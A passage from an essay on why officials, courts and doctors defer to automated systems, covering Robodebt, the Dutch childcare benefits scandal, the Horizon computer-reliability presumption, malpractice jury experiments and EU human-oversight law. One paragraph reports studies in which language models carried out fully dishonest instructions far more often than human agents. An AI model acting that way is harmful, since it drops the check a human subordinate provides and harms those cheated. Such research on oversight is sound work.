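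One of his main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. From the 1930s, railways, electricity companies and rival agencies attacked its projects, and the Corps responded with increasingly uniform rules for comparing costs and benefits. French state engineers also made economic calculations but had enough prestige to rely more on their own judgement. Porter (1996) adds in *Culture of Objectivity* that private know-how works best in close-knit groups, while explicit and impersonal reasoning suits larger publics. A welfare agency that writes to hundreds of thousands of strangers therefore has more reason to cite a formula than a village official who knows every claimant.

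Someone still has to decide what goes into the formula, such as the value of a farm that a dam will flood. Issues in Science and Technology's *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book, describes practitioners who know the errors and pitfalls in their methods while their discipline presents its numbers as perfectly impersonal. The review adds that environmental risk assessment has flourished even though everyone involved knows that values affect its results. Officials could perhaps admit more weaknesses in their numbers without losing their authority.

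The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison describe a related ideal, "mechanical objectivity", in their 2007 book *Objectivity*. In the nineteenth century, many scientists who made atlases of plants, crystals or organs came to prefer photographs and fixed procedures to idealised drawings, because they wanted to keep their own judgement out of the images. They accepted that some images would be blurred or untypical as a result, so "objective" meant free of human interference but not necessarily accurate.

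### From an impersonal rule to an unchallenged one

If officials and the public see a program as objective, a public body may find it easier to hand over decisions and harder to notice the program's mistakes. The table shows how this could happen. Much of the evidence comes from three scandals: Robodebt in Australia, childcare benefits in the Netherlands and the Horizon accounting system in Britain.

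| Step | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Managers present the program as one rule for everyone, so nobody has to defend a personal judgement | Indirect: Porter's history, and anecdotes such as Dawes's about the Oregon fellowship committee |
| Burden of proof | Officials assume that the program's figure is right, and the person affected must show that it is wrong | Direct: court findings on Horizon and the procedures in both benefit schemes |
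| Complaints | Officials treat each complaint as an isolated error, usually by the person complaining | Direct evidence that officials responded this way, but much less evidence of why |

How officials handle complaints matters because several complaints together can be strong evidence that a program is faulty, even if each is weak evidence alone. Suppose an official thinks the odds are 99 to 1 that a program is sound, and that a complaint like the one they received is three times as likely if the program is faulty. One complaint lowers the odds to 33 to 1. Five independent complaints lower them to about 0.4 to 1, so the program is more likely to be faulty than sound. But if the five complaints go to five officials who don't share them, each official will still think the program is almost certainly sound.

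Most of the systems in these scandals were simple rules or ordinary software, not modern AI. They are useful for studying how institutions respond to a machine's output, but they provide little evidence about how officials would respond to a system that can generate arguments for its answers.

### Robodebt

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The Robodebt scheme took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly across the year's fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported. As The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains, this assumed that people earned a stable income all year. The assumption often failed for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

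Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then studies and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging assigns the student A$1,000 every fortnight, so a truthful report of no income while studying looks false. If benefits fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned, the student would seem to owe A$500 a fortnight, or A$6,500 over 13 fortnights, despite owing nothing. The program did the sums correctly and treated everyone the same way, but this consistency did not make its results accurate.

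The government adopted the scheme as a budget measure in 2015. Government lawyers had advised the year before that debts calculated this way would be unlawful, but the proposal to Cabinet did not mention their advice. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the later inquiry. People who disputed a debt often had to find payslips from years earlier, and the department could use the average if they did not.

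Some of the people who doubted the scheme had legal authority. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that an administrative tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases while the scheme continued. The government did not appeal against these rulings. An appeal would have risked a public judgment against the whole scheme, whereas the rulings were unpublished and settled only the debt in question. The department could therefore treat each ruling as a problem with one person's debt.

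In November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began in 2015, the government announced it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. The Federal Court declared one such debt unlawful the same month, in a case the government no longer contested. The New Daily (2023) reports that the scheme had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, called income averaging a "patently unreliable methodology" in the preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, and the government accepted nearly all, at least in principle. They included a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, on which the government opened a consultation in November 2024. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims A$475 million on top of the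 2020 settlement.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefits in advance and reclaimed them from parents who turned out not to qualify. From 2013 it used a self-learning model, the closest thing to modern AI in the three cases, to score applications for risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* notes that the officials received no explanation for a high score, which gave them little to check it against.

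The model selected people for scrutiny, but a legal rule caused much of the harm. If parents could not document part of what they had paid for childcare, the authority reclaimed the whole benefit. A family that had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 might have to repay all €10,000. Officials also pursued many families without using any score, because they suspected the families' childminding agencies.

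In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of more than 200 families whose benefits it had stopped in 2014. The same year, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, advised it to compensate them, but her superiors did not act on the advice. Parents who went to court usually lost, because until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule, which came from the authority's reading of the law and not from a computer.

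A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the next month. A second parliamentary inquiry warned in 2024 that such a scandal could happen again. The government has set up a public register of the algorithms it uses. The register makes it easier to learn that a risk model exists, but it does not give parents the reasons for a score. Compensation began in 2020, but thousands of parents were still waiting for a final settlement five years later.

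Perceived objectivity probably explains less here than in the other two cases. Politicians had demanded tough action after news reports in 2013 about organised benefit fraud, and officials and courts applied a harsh rule that they could have applied without a computer.

### Horizon and the computer that was presumed right

Horizon was an accounting system, built by the technology company Fujitsu, that the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters, who ran the branches under contract, had to make up any shortfall. When Horizon showed one, the Post Office demanded the money and often brought its own prosecution against the sub-postmaster. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon.

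In English law, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors who wanted to use a computer record to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, just as Horizon arrived, and the courts went back to presuming that a computer had worked unless there was evidence to the contrary. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes this as a presumption that "the computer is always right" unless someone can show it is not.

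Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that the threshold for overturning the presumption is low in principle, and that once the defence has met it, the prosecution must prove the record's reliability to the criminal standard. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* objects that people without access to the system are unlikely to be able to get the necessary evidence. A sub-postmaster, for example, could see that a total was wrong but not the fault that had caused it.

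Sub-postmasters complained about Horizon from 2000, and many later testified that the Post Office had told them nobody else had such problems. In December 2019, twenty years after the first prosecutions, a High Court judge found that faults in Horizon could have caused shortfalls in branch accounts. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and found that the Post Office had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof, by treating a shortfall on Horizon as a real loss that the accused had to disprove. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by an Act of 24 May 2024.

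It is less clear how much the legal presumption contributed. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, from Bentham's Gaze, states that the Post Office relied on it in these prosecutions. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, from Post Office Scandal, says its writer knows of no sub-postmaster's case in which anyone quoted it. Both could be right, because a prosecutor can rely on a presumption without mentioning it unless the defence produces evidence against it. According to the New Law Journal, the Ministry of Justice blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. If the Post Office had disclosed the known faults, defendants could have used them to overturn the presumption.

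An earlier case suggests that judges could trust a computer even without the presumption. In the Parliamentary *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (Hansard, 2026), Lord Beamish describes the trial of June Tooby, a postmistress from County Durham. She told the judge that the computer was wrong and explained why, but he dismissed her argument out of hand. Her case concerned Capture, a system that the Post Office used before Horizon, so it probably predates the repeal of section 69. In *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, Thimbleby suggests that such reactions occur because computers are so impressive that people assume they must be reliable and see no point in questioning them in court.

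The first volume of the public inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Those who knew of the errors did not share judges' and juries' mistaken belief about the computer, but they benefited from it.

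### What to do about the presumption

In March 2026 a group of peers tried to abolish the presumption. Their amendment would have let a court use computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, cited a letter from the minister on other countries' rules. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, German systems must pass formal tests before anyone relies on their output, and India has a strict statutory process for authenticating digital evidence. Arbuthnot argued that criminal justice in those countries had not ground to a halt.

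Successive governments have answered that almost every criminal case now involves computer evidence, so a change would cause serious delays. Baroness Kidron replied that evidence so pervasive should not be above the law. One possible compromise, which the ministry has suggested, is to treat general digital evidence, such as text messages, differently from evidence that software has generated. A court seldom needs an expert to confirm that a phone stored a message correctly, but a shortfall in Horizon resulted from a long chain of calculations, and a fault in any of them could make an honest person appear to have stolen money.

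Hansard records that the peers withdrew their amendment after the minister promised to deal with the problem through court rules. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked, according to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). It approved a narrower draft for consultation with the peers. The draft would encourage lawyers to comply with existing conditions for admitting computer records as hearsay, so it would leave the presumption in place. The committee did not include even that change in *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which it made in June and which mostly took effect in October.

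The dispute over Capture, the older system, also continued. In March, according to Hansard, Lord Beamish complained that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal even though the government had agreed to compensate the victims. Flinders (2026), in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, reports that an influential group told the Post Office in June that there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe.

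### Experiments with officials

If officials defer to machines because machines seem objective, they should follow advice more readily when they think an algorithm produced it. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants read a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. In the first experiment, with 605 people, the algorithm's prediction had no more influence than the expert's.

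The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's apparent ethnic background. People were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this "selective adherence", the tendency to follow advice that fits one's stereotypes and disregard advice that does not. This tendency was about as strong for the human expert's advice as for the algorithm's.

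Selective adherence can make a fair program produce unfair results. Suppose a program wrongly flags 10 people in each of two equally large groups, one drawn from the majority population and one from a minority. If officials correct eight of the mistakes in the majority group but only four in the minority group, two people in the majority group and six in the minority group remain wrongly flagged. Auditors who examined only the program would find that it had treated the groups equally, and officials who followed the flags could sincerely say that the computer had chosen these people.

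However, the third experiment, which tested 1,345 civil servants, did not find selective adherence, and it again found no special deference to the algorithm. The researchers ran it shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which they suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group from before the scandal, so selective adherence may instead be weaker or less general than the second experiment implied. In *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call for more research on such biases that takes account of the institutions in which officials work.

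The child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a program to estimate the risk to each child, and for a time a software fault made it display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues used the fault to study decisions made under real working conditions. They reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Staff did not know about the fault, but they had information from the call and from county records that could make a score look implausible.

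These results count against the idea that officials generally defer to machines. They do not rule out deference where officials have no other evidence, as when a Dutch official received a high risk score without an explanation.

### Whether the public would prefer a machine

Public bodies may also expect citizens to welcome impersonal decisions. Surveys by IE University in Spain have asked people about this, but the results depend heavily on the question. In 2019, 25% of Europeans surveyed were in favour of letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of their country. In 2021, 51% were in favour of reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI that would have access to people's data.

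The increase does not show that support for government by AI doubled in two years. Someone could agree with the 2021 question mostly because they wanted fewer politicians, and a parliament with some AI members would still include humans. Opinion also varied between countries, with 66% of Spanish respondents in favour and 69% of British respondents against. The survey had about 250 respondents per country, so chance alone could move a national result by around six percentage points.

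Both surveys were done before ChatGPT, and neither asked respondents about decisions in their own cases. A person who would replace a distant politician with a machine may still want to speak to a human when wrongly told they owe a debt. The results fit Porter's view that impersonal methods appeal most where people distrust those in charge, but the questions did not separate that distrust from confidence in AI.

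### Savings and staff shortages

The desire to save money explains the adoption of Robodebt better than a belief in its objectivity does. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme describes it as a budget measure, and Holmes criticised how far public servants went to please ministers who wanted savings. Staff had previously looked into about 20,000 possible overpayments a year by hand. By late 2016 the automated scheme was starting about that many reviews every week. The department could do this only because it had stopped checking most cases manually, so proper checks would have removed much of the saving.

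Staff shortages can also make officials appear to trust a machine. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computerised interview to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in 100. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, reported in 2019 that clerks lacked time to consider the details, feared trouble with their supervisors and believed that the process was objective. Any of these reasons could lead a clerk to accept the result, so the low rate of changes cannot show how much each one mattered.

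These explanations can work together. A ministry may buy a program to save money and then defend it as objective, which works only if people believe it. Courts accepted this defence in many Horizon trials, but the tribunal members who examined Robodebt debts did not. They could see that dividing annual income by 26 does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, while few people in a criminal court could examine Horizon's code. A system's reputation for objectivity probably matters more where outsiders cannot inspect it.

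## How blame and liability favour the machine's answer

The clerks in Polish job centres who feared trouble with their supervisors had a reason to accept the computer's result whatever they thought of it. Doctors may have a similar reason, because they can lose a malpractice suit. If other people blame a professional more for overruling a machine than for following it, the professional may be safest following advice they believe is wrong.

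### A doubting doctor's choice

Take a doctor who disagrees with a program about which of two doses a patient needs. The wrong dose always harms the patient, and every harmed patient sues. Jurors find against 30% of doctors who followed wrong advice, because relying on an approved tool looks reasonable, and against 60% of doctors who overruled correct advice, because that looks negligent. The doctor thinks the program has a 60% chance of being wrong. With these invented figures, the doctor can expect the following from 100 such patients:

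| | The program is right (40 patients) | The program is wrong (60 patients) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The doctor follows it** | No harm | 60 harmed, 18 lawsuits lost | 60 harmed, 18 lawsuits lost |
| **The doctor overrules it** | 40 harmed, 24 lawsuits lost | No harm | 40 harmed, 24 lawsuits lost |

Overruling the program harms 20 fewer patients but loses six more lawsuits. A doctor who wanted only to avoid losing lawsuits would follow the program whenever

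chance that the program is wrong < *O* ÷ (*O* + *F*)

where *O* is the chance of losing after overruling correct advice and *F* is the chance of losing after following wrong advice. Here the limit is 60 ÷ 90, or two-thirds. If jurors treated both mistakes alike, it would be one-half, and the doctor could simply choose the dose they thought more likely to be right.

### The same dose with and without the machine's support

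*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested whether potential jurors judge doctors this way. The study analysed the answers of 1,356 American adults, who each read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system that her hospital routinely used recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. Her doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed her in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

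Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinions often decide a malpractice case. Higher ratings mean less blame:

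| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Non-standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Non-standard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

When Tobia and colleagues asked participants to rate doctors in 2020, a doctor scored 1.22 points higher if the AI system had recommended the dose given, whether or not that dose was standard. Choosing the standard dose raised the rating by only 0.68 points, so agreeing with the AI system mattered more than following medical custom. Participants also judged doctors who had accepted bad advice less harshly than doctors who had rejected good advice.

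The second American survey found the same ranking, but the AI system's support was worth only 0.42 points, about a third as much as before. People may have become less impressed by medical AI, or the slightly different wording of the question may have mattered.

Legal scholars had expected juries to punish doctors who followed a machine's advice to depart from standard care. Richard Anderson, who heads the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, still warns of this danger in KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026). In the experiments, however, rejecting such advice was little or no legally safer than accepting it. The clear incentive was to accept advice to provide standard care, because rejecting it carried some legal risk. Tobia and colleagues add that a doctor who is extremely confident that standard care will harm a patient should still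 reject the advice. The legal incentive is more likely to sway a doctor who has only moderate doubts.

### Mock juries and missed scans

Radiologists face a different choice, because a program may have marked something they missed. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in two imaginary lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed a lung cancer, and the patient died.

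The jurors read one of five versions, with or without an AI system and with or without its error rate. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Bettelheim give these results for the brain bleed:

| What the jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56% |
| The AI system also missed the bleed | 50% |
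| The AI system also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often its all-clear results were wrong | About 33% |
| The AI system flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI system had flagged the cancer, again more than when the system had missed it. Jurors who learned the system's error rate were less likely to find against a radiologist who had dismissed a flag.

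Bernstein thinks people mistakenly believe that AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". The effect of the error rates supports this explanation, but jurors had another reason to be harsher. Missing a bleed after dismissing a warning is a worse mistake than missing it with no warning, because the radiologist had more help. The jurors might have reacted the same way if a human colleague had flagged the scan, but the experiment did not test this.

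The jurors also knew that this flag was correct, but the radiologist did not. If 19 out of 20 flags are false alarms, a radiologist who dismisses all 20 after finding nothing on the scan will be right 19 times, but a jury will hear only about the one error. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on a similar problem that arose long before AI. Once someone has pointed out an abnormality and jurors can see it, he argues, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. An AI system points out the abnormality in advance, and *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions permanently store AI findings with the images. A patient's lawyer could then show the jury the mark that the radiologist dismissed.

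Bernstein's team also tested whether the verdict depends on how the radiologist reads the scan. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people acting as jurors read about a brain bleed that an AI system had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI result, 106 of 142 jurors (75%) sided with the patient. This fell to 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had read the scan once without AI and again with the AI result.

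The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, and the patient suffered the same brain damage. Jurors could even have blamed the second radiologist more for missing the bleed twice. Instead, they seem to have treated the first reading as a sign of care. A hospital could protect its staff by requiring that extra reading, but it would take some of the time the AI system was supposed to save.

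These people all read a short summary instead of sitting through a real trial. They heard no competing experts and did not debate the verdict with other jurors. Most successful malpractice claims end in a settlement, although lawyers base settlements partly on what they expect a jury to do. Real cases are also scarce. According to KevinMD, Anderson has seen almost no lawsuits related to AI.

### Pressure on doctors who do not share the belief

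Belief in machine rationality can lead people to delegate decisions even if they do not share that belief. A radiologist may know from experience that a program raises many false alarms. If the radiologist expects jurors to think the program is almost never wrong, dismissing an alarm is still risky. Tacconelli and colleagues suggest that such expectations may reach doctors indirectly, through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers' advice on managing risk. A hospital could therefore require staff to justify every override even if nobody there has unusual faith in the program.

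Fear of being sued can push doctors towards the machine's answer even before a court has ruled. In a survey of breast imaging specialists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

In diagnosis, though, liability gives doctors more reason to act on a machine's alarm than to rely on its all-clear. If a program flags a bleed that the radiologist cannot see, ordering another scan is legally safer than ignoring the flag. Another scan is also safer when the radiologist suspects a bleed and the program finds nothing, even though it means overruling the program. The all-clear would be a weak defence, since half the jurors sided with the patient when both the radiologist and the AI system had missed the bleed. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about "defensive medicine", in which doctors order extra tests that raise costs and make patients anxious.

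### Less outrage, and less honesty

Organisations may escape some blame by using a machine to make decisions. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues reported eight studies of this in *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (2023). Participants, including a sample of technology workers, read about companies whose hiring discriminated against women. They were less outraged when an algorithm had made the decisions than when a person had, and less likely to find the company legally liable.

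The main reason was that participants did not think the algorithm was prejudiced. An algorithm's perceived objectivity can therefore protect a company even after everyone knows its decisions were unfair. A rejected applicant loses the job whether or not anyone meant to discriminate, though it is reasonable to be angrier at someone who did. Companies also received less praise when an algorithm reduced inequality than when employees did, so using a machine reduces credit as well as blame.

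A machine can also make it easier for people to do something they would not do themselves. Nils Köbis and colleagues, in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature* in 2025, ran 13 studies with over 8,000 participants. In the main task, people saw the result of a die roll and reported it, earning more for higher numbers. Some reported the numbers themselves, while others instructed a program to report for them:

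| How people reported the die rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the numbers themselves | About 95% |
| They wrote rules for what the program should report | About 75% |
| They chose example data to train the program | About half |
| They set a goal for the program, between accuracy and profit | 12–16% |

Delegation increased cheating least when people had to spell out the lie, such as by telling the program to report a six whenever the die showed a one, and most when they could ask for profit and leave the details to the program. Some people who chose a setting between accuracy and profit may not have thought of themselves as cheating, which fits the idea that vague instructions let people distance themselves morally from the result. The pattern held whether people chose to delegate or had to.

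Further studies used instructions in ordinary language. People did not consistently ask AI agents to cheat more than they asked human agents, but language models were far more likely than humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. A human subordinate may refuse an improper order, and replacing them with a machine can remove that obstacle.

These studies involved cheating at dice for small sums, not critical decisions, and nobody had to believe that the machine reasoned well. They show that people may also delegate to avoid making a choice themselves. A manager who gives benefits software a savings target could similarly avoid deciding which families will lose their money.

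### Blame for the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human closest to an automated system often takes the blame for its failures. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, the operator protects the reputation of the system and its makers, despite having had little control over what the system did. One of her examples is the crash of Air France 447, after which the public paid more attention to the pilots' errors than to the design of the cockpit.

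In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators criticised both the driver and Uber's safety management. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Blame is hard to divide in this case because the driver was at fault for not paying attention, but Uber had given one person the tedious job of watching a machine that usually needed no help.

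In medicine, too, Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim wrote that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think the operator controls the technology. They noted that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI suppliers, regulators or the health systems that adopted the tools.

Elish's argument is compatible with Bigman's results, because Bigman's participants judged a company, while Elish writes about systems with an identifiable person in charge. An organisation that has a person review its algorithm's decisions might therefore attract less outrage for biased decisions and be able to blame the reviewer for mistakes. Following the machine is still risky for the reviewer, but less risky than overruling it and being wrong.

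### What legal protection for doctors would change

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants to shift some of this liability. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the AMA's October framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework also targets indemnification clauses, contract terms that can make a customer cover a supplier's legal losses.

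In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or supplier requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for harmful errors.

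The AMA has an interest in protecting its members, but doctors cannot always check what a program did. A recommendation may look plausible but rest on incomplete laboratory results that the doctor never sees. Suppliers can also use contracts to make doctors responsible. In an Alabama lawsuit over a patient's death, the developer of a heart-screening tool escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

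The law's effect on overruling would depend on its wording. If it protected doctors who followed a program but not those who overruled it, *F* in the earlier example would fall to zero while *O* stayed at 60%. Following the program would then be legally safer no matter how sure the doctor was that it was wrong. A law that also protected doctors who overruled a program for good, recorded reasons would avoid this problem. The demand for performance data could also help, since jurors in Bernstein's experiment were more lenient when they knew how often the AI system made mistakes.

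Making suppliers liable would give them a stronger reason to prevent errors, though not necessarily every kind. A supplier that had to pay for missed cancers but not for needless scans could protect itself by making its program flag more images, and radiologists would have more false alarms to dismiss.

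## Whether human review restores control

Laws that hold a doctor or an official responsible for a machine's decision assume that this person can catch its mistakes. The European Union has gone further than most governments by specifying what a human overseer must be able to do. Several recent experiments testing whether people can do it have had discouraging results.

### What European law requires

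The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many that help decide about credit, jobs, benefits and criminal cases. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
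- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override it;
- stop it safely.

The duty concerning automation bias is weak, because making people aware of the bias has had limited effects in experiments. In Skitka's study, teaching students about the bias reduced only commission errors, which are mistakes made by following wrong automated advice. In Qazi's study, physicians trained in AI still did worse when the advice was flawed.

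Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Checking separately could work better than working together, as the pairs in Skitka's flight simulator did.

Article 14 does not yet apply. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Council of the EU announced in *Artificial Intelligence* that they would be delayed. The delay took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as a program that scores benefit claims, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products.

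Article 22 of an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The article allows such decisions if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person has explicitly agreed to them, but it still requires safeguards, such as the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

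The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, since an organisation could have a person approve whatever the computer produces. In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, made one version of this loophole harder to use. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that lenders made the decisions.

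The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU therefore held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the result, because SCHUFA, which produced the score, would not count as making a decision, and the lender would not know how the score worked. Under the ruling, such scores are lawful only if one of the exceptions applies.

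The court looked at what lenders did with the score rather than who formally decided. By similar reasoning, Article 22 might still apply to a welfare office whose clerks confirmed nearly every result, as clerks did in the Polish job centres. But a low rate of changes does not prove that clerks are careless, because a program that was nearly always right would need few changes. An office could also raise the rate by having clerks change results at random, which would not improve its decisions.

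The European Commission proposed weakening Article 22, but EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among member states dropped the proposal. Negotiations on the wider package continue. White reported in October, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that the states had agreed on their position.

On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). One of his four proposed guardrails is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. He was mainly worried about AI that improves itself, but a doctor who uses a diagnostic program also has to notice when it is going wrong and step in.

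### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs time, information, competence, authority and a reason to disagree. Article 26 of the AI Act covers some of these by requiring organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

| What the reviewer needs | What happens without it | Does the AI Act require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | With 400 cases in an eight-hour day, each gets 72 seconds | Only if "support" includes time |
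| Information | Dutch benefits officials saw a high risk score but no reasons for it | Yes |
| Competence | The reviewer cannot recognise a wrong answer | Yes |
| Authority | The reviewer sees the mistake but cannot change the result | Yes |
| A reason to disagree | Polish clerks feared trouble with their supervisors | No |

An employer can unintentionally remove reviewers' incentive to disagree with an AI, for instance by rewarding them for the number of cases they close. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends dropping such targets and not assigning review to anyone who benefits when the output is approved. Courts also affect this incentive, since jurors who knew how often a program was wrong blamed radiologists less for dismissing its warning.

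### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green thinks that requiring human review can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that most people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. A rule may let an agency use an algorithm that is inaccurate, biased or too rigid for the decision, as long as a person reviews the output. If that person cannot reliably catch the errors, the objections to the algorithm still stand, but the agency can present the system as safe. It can also blame the reviewer when something goes wrong, as in Elish's account of moral crumple zones.

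Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could adopt the system.

The best argument for human review is that reviewers can be valuable even if they miss most errors. Child-protection staff in Allegheny County followed the program less often when its score was wrong, and about a tenth of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city improved on their program's recommendations. People also need someone who can consider facts the program lacks. An Australian student with a false Robodebt notice needed an official who could look at the payslips and cancel the debt, regardless of how well officials detected errors in general.

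Human review works better for appeals than for routine approval. In an appeal, the person affected gives the official new evidence and a reason to look closely, while a clerk who approves hundreds of results a day has neither.

Green does not propose removing people from decisions. The disagreement is over his view that agencies should hold back an algorithm when nobody knows whether human review works. Waiting is sensible if existing decisions are tolerable, but it also harms people if officials working alone make more mistakes than the algorithm would. His demand for evidence is harder to dispute, since an agency can test its reviewers before it relies on them.

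### Heart sounds and a failing program

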